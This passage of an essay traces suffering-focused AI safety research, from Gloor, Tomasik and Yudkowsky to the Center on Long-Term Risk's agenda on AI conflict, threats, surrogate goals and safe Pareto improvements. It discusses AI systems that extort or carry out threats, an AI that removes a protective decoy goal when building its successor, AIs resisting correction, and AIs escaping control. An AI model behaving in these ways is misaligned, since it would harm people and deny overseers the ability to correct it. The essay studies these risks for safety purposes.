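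The case against alignment research is that it also changes which failures happen. As methods improve, AIs that are still misaligned are more likely to have goals close to the intended ones. Builders might give an AI a definition of suffering that leaves out insect-like digital minds, and it might then fill nature simulations or games with them. An AI with a random goal would care just as little about these minds, but it would have less reason to create them, because creating sentient life is something humans value.

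Gloor included threats among these problems, because only an AI with human values would give others a reason to threaten what humans most abhor. He expected the great majority of cases where the builders get the goals themselves wrong to involve no more suffering than a typical unaligned AI would cause, and a few to involve far more.

Overall, he estimated that alignment work is "roughly neutral or slightly positive" if the people doing it pay little attention to downside-focused concerns, and strongly positive if they take great care to avoid the worst outcomes. He wanted precautions such as making AI systems willing to accept correction, which gives people more time to notice mistakes. He also suggested first building a limited AI that would stabilise the world and prevent arms races without containing a full account of human values. He thought work on bargaining and decision theory, some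 of which MIRI was already doing, could be highly effective too. In 2018 he still presented this research as part of alignment.

If the verdict is correct, a suffering-focused person who joins the field and works in the usual way achieves close to nothing by their own values. Leaving ordinary alignment work to others would then make sense even if the field had only ten people in it. But the largest gain Gloor describes comes from doing alignment work carefully rather than carelessly, and alignment researchers themselves are probably best placed to secure it. A group that stays out of the field has to hope that others will be careful.

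Gloor expected reasonably many alignment researchers to prefer robust, multi-layered methods, because that is sensible when a problem is complex and unfamiliar. He also expected the two camps to favour much the same approaches unless the field came to believe it had little time left. The more accurate this expectation is, the more safely suffering-focused researchers can leave alignment to others, and the less they could add by joining. He most warmly recommended AI policy and strategy, for anyone qualified to do it. In a note, he added that talent and motivation could make up for a difference of one or two orders of magnitude in value between kinds of work.

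### Near misses, step by step

In an essay written in 2018 or later on his website, Reducing Suffering, Tomasik explains the danger of almost succeeding at alignment. An AI with a goal unrelated to human concerns, such as making paperclips, may create minds as tools, but it doesn't aim to produce happiness or suffering. Alignment research moves the AI's goal towards what humans value, which includes minds and how they feel. An error at this stage can therefore affect the minds and feelings that the AI now has the power to shape.

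In a toy case he calls SignFlip, an AI contains a perfect description of what humanity values, but a stray cosmic ray or a programmer's missing minus sign makes it minimise those values instead of maximising them. A more accurate description makes the result worse. In a somewhat more realistic case, MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures, but it slightly misunderstands happiness and builds brains prone to depression, anxiety or worse. These minds would suffer much less intensely than those in SignFlip, because the AI is not trying to make them suffer.

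Tomasik then uses a deliberately simple calculation to ask whether teaching an AI to care about suffering is worth the risk. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. A perfectly compassionate AI could then prevent at most that millionth, whereas SignFlip would produce the maximum. If the chance of SignFlip exceeds one in a million, teaching the AI to care about suffering does more harm than good in expectation. People who want more of something rare, such as happiness, face this problem to a lesser degree, because if their goal flips, they lose only the small amount that would otherwise have existed.

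The result depends a lot on the first guess. If the default future contained a hundredth of the possible suffering, the threshold would be one in a hundred. Programmers can also guard against simple reversals, for example by having independent teams specify the goal. Such errors do happen. DiGiovanni cites a 2019 bug at OpenAI that led a language model to maximise the outputs people rated poorly, which its developers wanted it to minimise. The stakes were low, and the episode is little evidence of how often a mistake like this would survive in a system that mattered.

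Tomasik compares the effect of alignment research on the risk of near misses to the Laffer curve, which shows tax revenue as zero at tax rates of 0 and 100 per cent and highest somewhere in between. Near misses hardly occur without alignment research, because no one is aiming at human values, and they do not occur if the research is perfect. The risk peaks somewhere in between, so whether one more researcher raises or lowers it depends on which side of the peak the field is on.

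In a simple model, the effect of research on the risk of a near miss depends on what everyone else does. The risk is the chance that builders aim an AI at human values multiplied by the chance that they get those values slightly wrong. Suppose that research at level x, on a scale from 0 to 1, makes the first chance x and the second 1 − x. Moving from 0.2 to 0.3 then raises the risk from 0.16 to 0.21, while moving from 0.7 to 0.8 lowers it from 0.21 to 0.16. Now suppose that companies will aim at human values whatever anyone else does. The first chance is then fixed near 1, so the risk is about 1 − x and more research always reduces it.

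In *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*, Tobias Baumann, who later co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, gave a reason to expect something like the second situation. He argued that a powerful system that does not reliably do what its owner wants is of little economic use, so if AI develops gradually, strong commercial pressure will push towards alignment. In the comments, Gloor wrote that the worst failures would never arise if nobody tried to align AI. Baumann was not sure of this, since a completely misaligned AI might cause suffering incidentally or fight with aligned ones. He added that even if Gloor was right, people were already working on alignment, and it was unclear whether *additional* work would make near misses more or less likely.

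Commercial pressure does not settle the question either. Companies mainly want systems that follow instructions rather than systems that pursue human values in full, so the model's first chance may be well below 1. Tomasik was also unsure whether near misses are worse overall than the alternatives. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might understand human values well enough to avoid creating minds in the most extreme agony, whereas a paperclip maker would have no such inhibition. He thought that people worried about near misses could do more by promoting research on avoiding them than by trying to increase or reduce alignment work in general. That seems right, because the argument gives a suffering-focused researcher a weak reason to stay away from alignment and a much better one to influence how others do it.

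### Hyperexistential separation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI and one of the most prominent researchers concerned with extinction, had already considered the same problem. He coined the term "hyperexistential risk" for the risk of an AI whose effects would be worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017), he proposed that designers keep an advanced AI's design far from that of any such AI, so that no small error could turn one into the other.

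If V is a complete description of human values, an AI that maximises V is only one reversed sign away from an AI that maximises −V. Yudkowsky also pointed out that if an AI pursues V and its designers have not made it immune to extortion, an opponent can use the lowest point of V to work out exactly what to threaten.

Yudkowsky first considered adding a decoy, W, to the AI's goal. W would make the AI regard some harmless event as the worst thing possible, such as a particular meaningless code appearing on a piece of paper. A reversed AI would then fill the universe with such papers, and an extorter would threaten to produce them. This resembles the surrogate goals that CLR's researchers later studied. Yudkowsky argued that this simple version would fail because a capable AI would notice that its dislike of the papers was the only reason anyone would produce them, and would leave W out when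 it built its successor. The decoy might work if the event would happen occasionally anyway, but only if W's weight was small enough that the AI did not spend all its effort preventing the event.

Yudkowsky preferred not to give early systems a full account of human values, especially the part that identifies things worse than death. An AI that performs limited tasks and avoids unapproved side effects lacks the information needed to work out what people would find most horrible. Gloor cited Yudkowsky when he gave the same advice in 2018. Sotala and Gloor had already recommended it, noting that it would also give extorters less to exploit.

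This is good evidence that people focused on extinction do think about the worst outcomes. Yudkowsky considered them so bad that even tiny probabilities were worth reducing, but he also explained why they would not be his main concern. He argued that most simple goals would lead an AI merely to kill everyone, and that any AI powerful enough to save the world is close to one that destroys it. Outcomes worse than death are a much smaller target, so designers can stay well away from them. Gloor agreed about the odds in a comment under his own post. He wrote that future people would bring about very good outcomes on purpose, whereas the very worst outcomes require things to go wrong in very specific ways.

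Invented numbers show how the odds affect priorities. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10 per cent and the chance of a hellish future is 0.1 per cent. Suppose also that a year's work could cut either chance by a tenth, and that the futures it saves turn out well. Score a good future 1 and extinction 0. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally might score the hellish future −1, which makes the year worth 0.01 if spent preventing extinction and 0.0002, or 50 times less, if spent preventing the hellish future. For someone who scores the hellish future −1,000, a year spent preventing it is worth about 0.1, ten times as much as a year spent preventing extinction. Neither person has made a mistake, so researchers focused on extinction underweight the worst outcomes only by the second person's values.

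Gloor says in a note that every decent person wants to avoid the worst failures of alignment. Once researchers have dealt with the obvious ones, upside-focused people will find other parts of the problem more promising, while for downside-focused people it remains as important as anything to reduce a very small probability to an extremely small one. Both camps can support separation, because it is a design rule and takes little work compared with years of research. Studying how powerful AIs would bargain and make threats takes much more work, and on Gloor's account upside-focused people would probably stop working on it first.

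The focus on extinction may also rest partly on a mistake. Some effective altruists argue that people who are unsure of their values should put survival first, because later generations will know more and can decide then whether and how to colonise space. Gloor replied that this works only if careful and compassionate people are in charge of the future, in which case most of the bad futures will not happen. He was worried about futures in which such people never gain control. He accepted a weaker version of the argument, partly because our descendants may discover facts that change which risks look worst.

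Gloor also disagreed with the philosopher Toby Ord's claim that moral theories which do not judge acts only by their consequences should put particular emphasis on preventing extinction. Gloor thought it more natural to count such theories as averse to extinction but downside-focused. Someone who believes in rights may care much more that humanity does not commit an atrocity on a cosmic scale than that it creates trillions of happy lives. DiGiovanni similarly cites the common view that each additional miserable life is just as bad however many there already are, while additional happy lives matter less and less. If these views are widespread, the suffering-focused group had more potential allies than its size suggested, although holding such a view does not by itself lead someone to work on AI.

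### Baumann makes threats a separate topic

Baumann proposed worst-case AI safety as a counterpart to alignment. Its researchers would study how to design an AI that reliably avoids s-risks, rather than one that reliably pursues human values. The field would include fail-safe measures, which matter only if alignment fails, but also measures such as surrogate goals, which could protect even a perfectly aligned AI.

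Baumann divided the problem into suffering that an AI causes as a by-product of pursuing its goals and suffering that results from escalating conflicts. To prevent the second kind, he wanted designers to make sure that nobody has a reason to create suffering in order to extort their AI, and that their AI does not itself make illegitimate threats, or at least does not carry them out. He thought these two tasks were, on the face of it, about equally important. Conflict had been a short item at the end of a list in Gloor's 2016 report, with no proposal attached, but Baumann made it half of the technical problem.

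Baumann thought it would be a "striking coincidence" if alignment work were also the most effective way to reduce s-risks. One commenter disagreed, noting that a search engine uses the same algorithms to answer very different queries. Baumann accepted that alignment methods are general and that someone could use them to give an AI the goal of reducing s-risks, but he expected people in practice to use them for "human values" or some economic purpose. The objection is still strong for anyone who thinks most future suffering would come from misaligned AI, and Gloor agreed that such a person should simply work on the top priorities in alignment.

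Like Gloor in 2016, Baumann thought worst-case safety was probably somewhat more tractable than alignment because its goal is less ambitious. He added that the main difficulty might be getting any reliable guarantee about how an advanced AI will behave, in which case worst-case safety would be nearly as hard as alignment.

Baumann was careful to consider future work when he judged neglectedness, writing that a problem is not neglected if people will predictably devote a lot of resources to it later. He expected alignment to attract many more people as its importance became clear, and saw no economic incentive for precautions against s-risks. The claim about incentives is most convincing for suffering as a by-product, since the victims would be digital minds with no money and no vote. It is less convincing for extortion, because an owner whose AI gives in to threats loses resources and will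 want protection. Owners have weaker reasons to stop their own AI from making threats that might profit them, though customers and governments could give them some. Of the topics Baumann grouped together, protection against extortion was the most likely to attract other researchers.

Gloor's comment under the post also shows how much his views had changed since 2016. He now thought most of the ideas in *Suffering-focused AI safety* were inapplicable and too "clumsy" compared with the most promising approaches to alignment, and he disliked many of the technical ideas on a list by Baumann for similar reasons. He tentatively gave priority to research on bargaining and threats, the decision theory behind them, surrogate goals, and ways of using AI to make the world safer before anyone had fully specified human values. He asked people who understood alignment well and were interested in these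 questions to contact him.

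## 2019 to 2020: the decision to work on conflict and threats

By the end of 2018, Gloor's colleagues had come to share much the same priority. When the Effective Altruism Foundation (2018) published its plans for 2019, a reader asked what its research offered that other organisations concerned with the long-term future did not. The foundation replied that only its philosophical focus was different, and that in practice this meant focusing on conflict involving AI systems.

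The plans themselves were broader. They covered decision theory and bargaining, fail-safe measures, and macrostrategy, the study of the large questions that determine what to aim for in the long run. EAF particularly wanted progress on preventing conflicts involving AI systems and on alignment. In alignment, its researchers wanted to learn how each approach affects the kinds of failure that occur and how to make the approaches more robust. This alignment work was close to the careful kind that Gloor had rated strongly positive for downside-focused people earlier that year.

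A year later, alignment had dropped out of the main plans. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Our plans for 2020* (2019), the group had worked mainly on s-risks from conflict during 2019. It considered near misses very important, along with malevolence and the rights of digital minds, but had left all three out of its new research agenda because they did not fit the agenda's scope.

EAF had counted the lack of a published agenda among its mistakes of 2018. In 2019 it hired Jesse Clifton, a doctoral student in statistics, to work part-time, and he became the agenda's main author. The group also held three workshops, in Berlin, in the San Francisco Bay Area and near London, and said they had improved its priorities. The Bay Area workshop brought together 21 researchers from organisations such as DeepMind, OpenAI and MIRI. Clifton's agenda appeared in instalments on LessWrong, a forum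 on rationality and AI, from December 2019, and on the group's own website in January 2020.

### Three adjectives and one reason

In the preface, the Center on Long-Term Risk distinguished s-risks that arise from malevolence, accident and conflict. It believed that those from conflict were "among the most important, tractable, and neglected of these". CLR compared conflict only with other sources of s-risk there, not with alignment, so the preface does not directly show which of the two to work on.

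CLR gave a reason only for the work's importance. It thought that threats against altruistic values, made by powerful AI systems or by people using them, might be among the largest sources of expected suffering. Strategic threats had endangered civilisation before, notably in the Cold War, and transformative AI could greatly increase the damage they do. The Cold War is good evidence that threats are dangerous, but weaker evidence about threats that are carried out, because neither superpower launched its missiles at the other. It also provides little evidence about threats that exploit a target's compassion, since each side was threatening the other's own survival. CLR did not estimate how often threats would fail and be carried out, or compare the resulting suffering with what accidents might cause.

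The preface gives no argument for calling the work "tractable" or "neglected." At the end of 2020, the Center on Long-Term Risk was still planning a post explaining why it focused on bargaining between AI systems that learn. Clifton gave reasons in a 2021 post for the Center, but warned that a thorough discussion of priorities was beyond the post's scope.

Clifton argued, much as Gloor had in 2016, that the problem was tractable because preventing catastrophic conflict should be easier than preventing it and also getting everything else people want from AI. He then raised two objections. The best way to prevent catastrophic conflict might be to work on the more general problems of alignment and cooperation, and avoiding conflict after alignment has failed could be harder than making that failure less likely. He still thought the direct approach was worth trying because so few people had explored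 it and researchers would learn a lot from the attempt. That is a good reason for a small group to spend a few years on the problem, but not to continue if they find that progress is slow.

Clifton argued that two kinds of work were neglected. Hardly anyone outside CLR did technical work on preventing the kinds of misalignment that lead to vast suffering, and he expected this to continue because of what most safety researchers cared about. Hardly anyone worked on cooperation failures between well-aligned systems either, though he noted that interest was growing. The first claim rests on a difference in values, while the second depends on how many people were working on the problem, a number he did not give.

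### What the agenda proposed

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) is about preventing cooperation failures involving AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Cooperation failures are interactions that destroy value the parties could have kept, such as wars, coercion and arms races. They can happen between independent AI systems or between people using powerful but narrow AI tools.

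Clifton began with Fearon's three explanations for war between rational opponents. They may be unable to commit to a settlement, they may have private information that they have reason to misrepresent, or they may be fighting over something they cannot divide. Clifton set the third aside with an example from the political scientist Robert Powell. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries want a territory worth 100 to each, that the first has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and that each side would suffer losses of 20 in the war. Fighting is worth 40 to the first country and 20 to the second. If both trust a simulator that gives the same odds, they can let one simulated war decide who gets the territory. That is worth 60 to the first country and 40 to the second, because they avoid the losses of war without having to divide the territory. This leaves commitment and private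 information as the more plausible causes, and two parts of the agenda deal mainly with them.

In a single encounter, a threat should not be credible if carrying it out would hurt the threatener, who gains nothing by doing so once the target has refused. Clifton listed several ways this reasoning can fail. The threatener may have a reputation to keep up. People punish unfair treatment even at their own expense, for example by rejecting a low offer in an experiment though they then get nothing, and AI systems might pick up the same habit. A threatener may also have removed its own option of backing down, which AI could make much easier because a system might be able to rewrite itself and show others its code.

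The same ability could also help prevent conflict. In a construction by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, two players in a prisoner's dilemma each submit a program that can read the other's code. Each program cooperates if the other is identical to it and betrays otherwise. Neither player can then do better by submitting a different program, because the other player's program would betray it. Clifton wanted to know how far such results extend beyond one-off games between two players, and what happens if a player can verify only part of the other's code.

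Two systems may each rush to commit to a threat first, like two drivers heading for a collision who both throw out their steering wheels. Clifton suggested that each system instead commit to carrying out its threat only if the other rejects a particular split of the prize. Neither carries out its threat if both calculate the split by the same formula, but if one uses a formula that gives it 60 per cent and the other insists on half, both still carry out their threats.

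The other main proposal was surrogate goals, which Baumann and Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher who had worked at FRI, developed. The target makes its harmless surrogate slightly cheaper to threaten than its real goal. Clifton illustrated the idea with these payoffs:

| Threatener's choice | Target gives in | Target refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Threaten the real goal | Target −5, Threatener 5 | Target −10, Threatener −2 |
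| Threaten the surrogate goal | Target −5, Threatener 5 | Target 0, Threatener −1.9 |
| Make no threat | Both 0 | Both 0 |

Threatener does at least as well by threatening the surrogate as by threatening the real goal, whatever Target does. If Target refuses, Target loses nothing it cares about instead of losing 10. Threats become only a little more attractive. With these numbers, Threatener gains on average from threatening the real goal if the chance that Target gives in is above 28.6 per cent, and from threatening the surrogate if that chance is above 27.5 per cent.

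The proposal works only if Target would give in to threats against the surrogate as readily as to threats against the real goal, and can convince Threatener of this. Clifton expected convincing Threatener to be difficult, because an advanced AI's goals will probably be hard to identify from outside. He also worried that Target might adopt a second surrogate to protect the first, then a third to protect the second, and so on. Each new surrogate has to be more attractive to threaten than the last, so Target could end up giving away much more than it would have with only one.

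In the strategy and governance part of his agenda, Clifton was cautious about the plausible view that a world with one dominant AI power would be safer from conflict than a world with several, because scholars of international relations disagree about which distributions of power are most stable. He also asked whether transparency would slow the race to make commitments, by exposing dangerous ones early, or speed it up, because a commitment influences rivals only if they can see it. He acknowledged that the agenda itself could do harm, since better theories of commitment might make threats more effective. Some historians think the naive use of formal models made Cold War strategy worse. This is a serious reason to doubt the agenda's tractability, because progress on the theory could increase the threats it was meant to reduce.

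**Present-day architectures.** Clifton proposed experiments with existing machine-learning systems. Two AI agents could agree on a welfare function, a formula that combines how well each does into one score, and then choose the behaviour that maximises it. Each would watch the other for deviations and punish any it detected. The harshest punishment, doing as much damage to the other as possible for ever, supports cooperation in theory, but Clifton thought it extremely dangerous in practice. Clifton also asked whether training many agents together would give them human habits such as taking revenge even when it harms them too.

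People may supervise advanced AI systems or use them as delegates, so the outcome of a negotiation may depend on human psychology. Clifton wanted experiments on when people believe an AI's commitments and how they respond to its threats. He thought threats against whatever a delegate's human owner values most might be much worse than threats against the delegate's resources.

**Decision theory.** The last part was about what it means to choose rationally, especially when agents reason alike. Clifton used an example that Oesterheld had adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Each of 20 people chooses privately between adding $2 to everyone else's payment and adding $5 to their own. If all choose the first, each gets $38, and if all choose the second, each gets $5. Someone who considers only what their own choice causes takes the $5, but someone who treats their choice as evidence of what 19 similar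 reasoners will do may prefer to cooperate. In a very large universe, AI systems could in principle cooperate in this way with distant agents they will never meet. Because so much might be at stake, Clifton wrote that getting an AI's decision theory right may be even more important than giving it the correct goals. He also conceded that the formal tools might be of little use for understanding the AI systems people actually build, particularly opaque machine-learning systems.

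### What alignment researchers would have left alone

Some parts of the agenda overlapped with existing work much more than others did. Clifton noted that his questions about strategy resembled those in an AI governance research agenda by Allan Dafoe at Oxford. His section on human oversight relied on schemes that alignment researchers had proposed. MIRI had long worked on decision theory, and machine-learning researchers were already publishing on cooperation between learning agents.

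Bargaining was different because alignment research is about how one system relates to the people it works for. A writer for the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of research in the field, noted that much of safety research focused on a single agent and described a series by the researcher Richard Ngo as a departure from this. Surrogate goals, careful commitments and the credibility of threats all concern what happens between a system and its opponents, and they matter even if alignment succeeds. The same is true of a few questions in the other parts, such as how to keep threats away from what a human owner values most. Alignment researchers had little professional reason to take up these topics in 2019, and a newcomer from CLR would have found few others working on them.

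### Shah, Flo and Clifton

The discussion under the preface began when a reader asked whether a focus on s-risks led to different technical goals, since the six headings did not suggest that it did. Clifton answered that it changed which problems researchers put first and made them more alert to the dangers of near misses. He added that he had tried to choose directions especially important for reducing s-risks but also valuable to people without that concern.

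Rohin Shah, who ran the newsletter, posted its summary of the agenda there, written by a colleague named Flo. In an added opinion, Flo thought extortion could plausibly play an important part in the worst outcomes, but was more worried about AI systems that meet conditions unlike their training and resist correction. Flo still welcomed the focus on cooperation because it seemed useful in many scenarios and on most value systems.

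Shah agreed that the agenda made sense for someone who believes that s-risks far outweigh extinction. He thought its problems were neglected, and that conflict and carried-out threats were the most plausible way for vast suffering to come about, because an AI without moral concerns would have no particular reason to make people suffer instead of letting them die out. But he expected other safety research to do more good on value systems that rank s-risks as worse than extinction, but not overwhelmingly so, because an AI that doesn't care about people seemed to him both more likely and easier to address by technical means.

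Believing that a future of vast suffering is worse than extinction is not enough to meet this standard, because Shah also weighs how probable each outcome is and how much researchers can do about it. His judgment therefore supports CLR's choice for its own members but counts against it for most other people, including many who take s-risks seriously.

One reader questioned Shah's claim that there are few paths to s-risks. The reader argued that if an intergalactic civilisation spent 0.01 per cent of its resources on nature simulations or realistic games containing suffering minds, the total suffering would exceed all that in Earth's history, and so meet CLR's definition of an s-risk at the time. The reader added that such cases might be unusually tractable, since a small group that strongly opposed them might win against a majority that only weakly preferred them. Shah replied that he had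 meant the largest s-risks, in which an AI deliberately produces suffering. During the same discussion CLR switched to its current definition, which the simulations might not meet. The reader's point about tractability still applies, and it favours campaigning against suffering that arises as a by-product, which requires no theory of threats.

Another reader objected that some of the agenda would help with ordinary alignment, such as studying when people believe an AI's commitments. Shah still wouldn't recommend working on those parts, because he thought other options had far more impact. But he rewrote his comment, which had sounded as if he thought the agenda was useful only for s-risks, and said it could be quite important for strategy research.

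### Work that everyone values

Clifton's way of choosing directions is in tension with the argument from neglectedness. If work on cooperation is as widely useful as Flo thought, many other people have reason to do it, so the field is unlikely to stay small. In 2021 the Center on Long-Term Risk made an even stronger claim for its usefulness, calling more cooperative AI "robustly valuable for everybody interested in shaping the long-run future". In the 2021 post Clifton cited several new research agendas, written for reasons other than s-risks, as evidence that conflict work was important, but they are also evidence that it was becoming less neglected.

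Shah's comments suggest how both claims could be true for a time. He thought the work useful but put other things first. If everyone in the field does the same, a problem can be valuable to all of them and still have almost no one working on it. This lasts only until the work they put first gets crowded. Suppose the invented split of 100 people on alignment and 5 on conflict grows to 1,000 and 50. The suffering-focused newcomer from that example still does ten times as much good by choosing conflict, but one more person in either field now does only a tenth as much good as before.

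The argument from values therefore holds up better than the argument from headcounts as the field grows, provided the newcomer works on something that others value less. Preventing wars between AI systems hardly qualifies, but it is much more plausible that others place less value on making sure that an AI that has escaped control does not want to inflict suffering, or that threats against compassionate people target something harmless. Clifton had grouped all of these under cooperation, and CLR could have used the exchange with Shah to sort them by how likely others were to work on them.

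CLR had reasons besides neglectedness to seek common ground with other safety researchers. It reported that its work had received less attention because people worried about extinction and people worried about s-risks had collaborated little until 2018. After asking for feedback, it shifted from public moral advocacy towards research, which it considered more pressing anyway. In 2019 it worked with Nick Beckstead of the Open Philanthropy Project, a large foundation that funds much of effective altruism, on guidelines for how each side should write about the other's concerns. CLR expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and Open Philanthropy awarded EAF $1 million over two years. An agenda that safety researchers could endorse also made it easier to find collaborators.

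If those collaborators then took over part of the work, CLR would have less reason to do that part itself. It would welcome this, because its mission was to reduce s-risks, whoever did the research. The danger was that newcomers would study the more pleasant questions about cooperation and neglect threats.

### Money, staff and plans

The budgets show how small the whole effort was:

| Year | Budget | Expected full-time equivalents | Budget per full-time equivalent |
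|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $925,000 | 12 | about $77,000 |
| 2020 | $994,000 | 7.4 | about $134,000 |
| 2021 | $1,830,000 | 13.7 | about $134,000 |

Costs per person rose in 2020 because the group lost its free offices and moved from Berlin to London. The 2019 staff had also raised money for other charities, so the fall to 7.4 staff did not mean less research. By the end of 2020 the staff had grown to about 10. During the year CLR hired six researchers, four of them full-time, and took on nine summer fellows from 67 applications. Not all of the new researchers studied bargaining. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, published mainly on how and when AI might take over. Even so, the field was so small that, by CLR's own reasoning about neglectedness, each new hire added noticeably less than the last.

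CLR had more trouble finding people to fund than finding money. Its grant fund made six grants worth $221,306 in 2019 and had another $600,000 that it could not spend, partly because it had failed to fill a grantmaking post. In 2020 the fund made three grants, all to help junior researchers build skills. CLR concluded that it first had to publish technical work of its own as an example of what it wanted to support. A simple model in which early researchers achieve the most doesn't account for how much of their time goes into defining the problem for those who come later, or for the years their results may take to appear.

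For 2021 CLR planned to "build a field around bargaining in artificial learners", using game theory and multi-agent reinforcement learning. Its researchers had concluded from their work in 2020 that AI developers could reduce the risk of failed bargains by coordinating on certain features of their systems, much as the two drivers above need to agree on a formula. CLR intended to publish papers on the basic technical problems, finish software tools for experiments and fund similar work by others. It also considered spinning off a machine-learning laboratory for multi-agent safety and founding a university institute, possibly on decision theory and AI.

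### Malevolence as a second focus

CLR's other focus area for 2021 was malevolence. The preface had listed it beside conflict as a source of s-risk, but the agenda had left it out. Althaus and Baumann (2020) made the case for working on it in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*. They pointed out that Hitler, Stalin and Mao all showed signs of what psychologists call the dark tetrad: narcissism, psychopathy, sadism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends). People with such traits often seek power, and advanced AI might let one of them take permanent control of the world, with nobody left to restrain any sadistic wishes.

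Althaus and Baumann proposed research on tests for these traits that subjects cannot cheat, which institutions could use to screen candidates for powerful positions. They acknowledged that the evidence was weak, since atrocities may owe more to political instability and ideology than to personality, and historians may look harder for malevolence in leaders who did great harm. They were only somewhat confident that malevolent leaders worsen broad risks such as war between great powers.

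CLR had few people to divide between the two priorities. It wanted a research lead and at least two full-time researchers for each of its main areas. Its examples were the technical side of bargaining, malevolence, acausal trade (cooperation between agents that cannot affect each other) and AI governance. Those four areas would need at least 12 researchers, more than its entire staff at the time. CLR had not yet decided how important malevolence was compared with its other work, and planned to spend part of 2021 finding out.

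Malevolence raises the same difficulty as cooperation. Althaus and Baumann argued that keeping malevolent people from power is good on almost every moral view, which again implies that others should be willing to help. 80,000 Hours later reviewed the topic in *Risks from malevolent actors* and classed it as "sometimes recommended", with fewer known opportunities for high-impact work than its top problems.

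Althaus and Baumann also expected malevolent people to make threats more readily and to care less about peaceful settlements, and they feared that AI systems might inherit these tendencies. Such tendencies could make surrogate goals fail. In Clifton's payoffs, Threatener prefers to threaten the surrogate because it loses 1.9 by carrying out that threat and 2 by carrying out the real one. If Threatener enjoyed the victims' suffering enough to add 1 to its payoff, it would lose only 1 by carrying out the real threat, and it would go back to threatening what Target actually cares about. CLR's plan to study how a preference for creating suffering could arise in AI systems was therefore partly a test of its bargaining proposals, which assume that the opponent has no such preference.

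## 2020 to 2026: what conflict research produced, as a test of tractability

CLR called conflict work tractable before anyone had done much of it. Over the next six years, its researchers and their collaborators proved theorems about idealised players, ran experiments on learning agents and language models, and drafted proposals for AI companies. The theoretical and experimental findings are limited to the theorems' assumptions and the systems and situations tested, and they don't make conflict less likely until developers change the AI systems they release.

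### Surrogate goals

Surrogate goals, which deflect threats towards something harmless, were the most concrete remedy in Clifton's agenda. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a business owner, Bob, whose AI agent minds Alice burning $100 of her own money as much as her spending $100 on advertisements against him. If Alice threatens to burn the money and the agent refuses her demand, Bob loses nothing even if she follows through.

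Bob could instead order his agent never to give in, but that would leave Alice worse off and give her a reason to oppose the arrangement. He could also pay her to leave him alone, but he would have to work out how much her threat was worth. A surrogate goal avoids both problems.

Clifton had made the surrogate threat slightly easier to carry out than the real one, so that the threatener would prefer it. Oesterheld and colleagues mention another solution, which is to make the agent a little less willing to give in to the real threat. But if Alice never notices the surrogate goal, Bob's agent will refuse more real threats than he wanted.

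### Safe Pareto improvements

Caspar Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer generalised the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021). In their set-up, each owner has a delegate, perhaps an AI system, play a game on the owner's behalf. The owners do not know how the delegates will play and do not assign probabilities to the possibilities. Before play begins, the owners can agree to change the game by altering the delegates' available moves or the payoffs they pursue. The new game is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) on the original if every owner does at least as well under it, however the delegates would have played the original, and at least one owner can do better.

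Oesterheld and Conitzer established this without knowing how the delegates play, using two assumptions. The first is that delegates never choose a move that does worse than some other move whatever the opponent does, so deleting such moves doesn't change how they play. The second is that delegates play equivalent games equivalently. Two games are equivalent, or isomorphic, if their moves pair off so that each player's payoffs in one are a rescaled version of that player's payoffs in the other, as with temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) contains a formal version of the second assumption: at least one such pairing must match the outcome of one game to the outcome of the other.

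Suppose two mining companies send AI delegates to divide a deposit. A settlement is worth 50 to each company on average. In 10 per cent of cases both delegates hold out and sabotage the other side's equipment, which costs each company 100. On average, each company loses 10 to sabotage and makes 35 overall. Now the companies instruct both delegates to leave the equipment alone if the talks fail, print a certain message in a log instead, and treat that message as exactly as bad as the sabotage. The delegates face the same choices with the same payoffs as before, so they hold out as often and reach the same settlements. But there is no sabotage, so each company makes 45 on average.

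The companies don't have to agree that the failure rate is 10 per cent. If one believes it is 2 per cent and the other 30, they expect to gain 2 and 30 respectively. They also don't have to agree on who would have won. This is an advantage over negotiating a fair division, because two parties who each expect to win will both reject an even split.

The guarantee holds only if the delegates play as they would if failure were still dangerous. If they realise that failure has become harmless and start holding out 60 per cent of the time, each company makes only 20, less than the 35 it made when failure was dangerous. With these numbers, the arrangement leaves the companies worse off once the failure rate passes 30 per cent.

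### What the theorems add

Later work showed how much more the players can gain if they can make other kinds of binding promise. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) begins with a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other. Call them Ada and Ben. Each can dare or swerve. Ben can also concede, which gives Ada 8 and him nothing, but he never would, because swerving always gives him more.

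Instead of driving, the two play a "token game". Each writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, they reveal the papers at the same time, and then they do what they promised to do for that combination.

| Ada and Ben choose | Original payoffs (Ada, Ben) | Token game (Ada, Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Ada dares, Ben swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Ada swerves, Ben dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
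| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the games are equivalent, and neither driver does worse in any row. If Ada writes "dare" and Ben writes "swerve", Ben concedes in reality and Ada pays him 3 of her 8. If both write "dare", they draw lots and either crash for real, with a 5 in 12 chance, or both swerve. Crashes are therefore less likely under the agreement but still possible.

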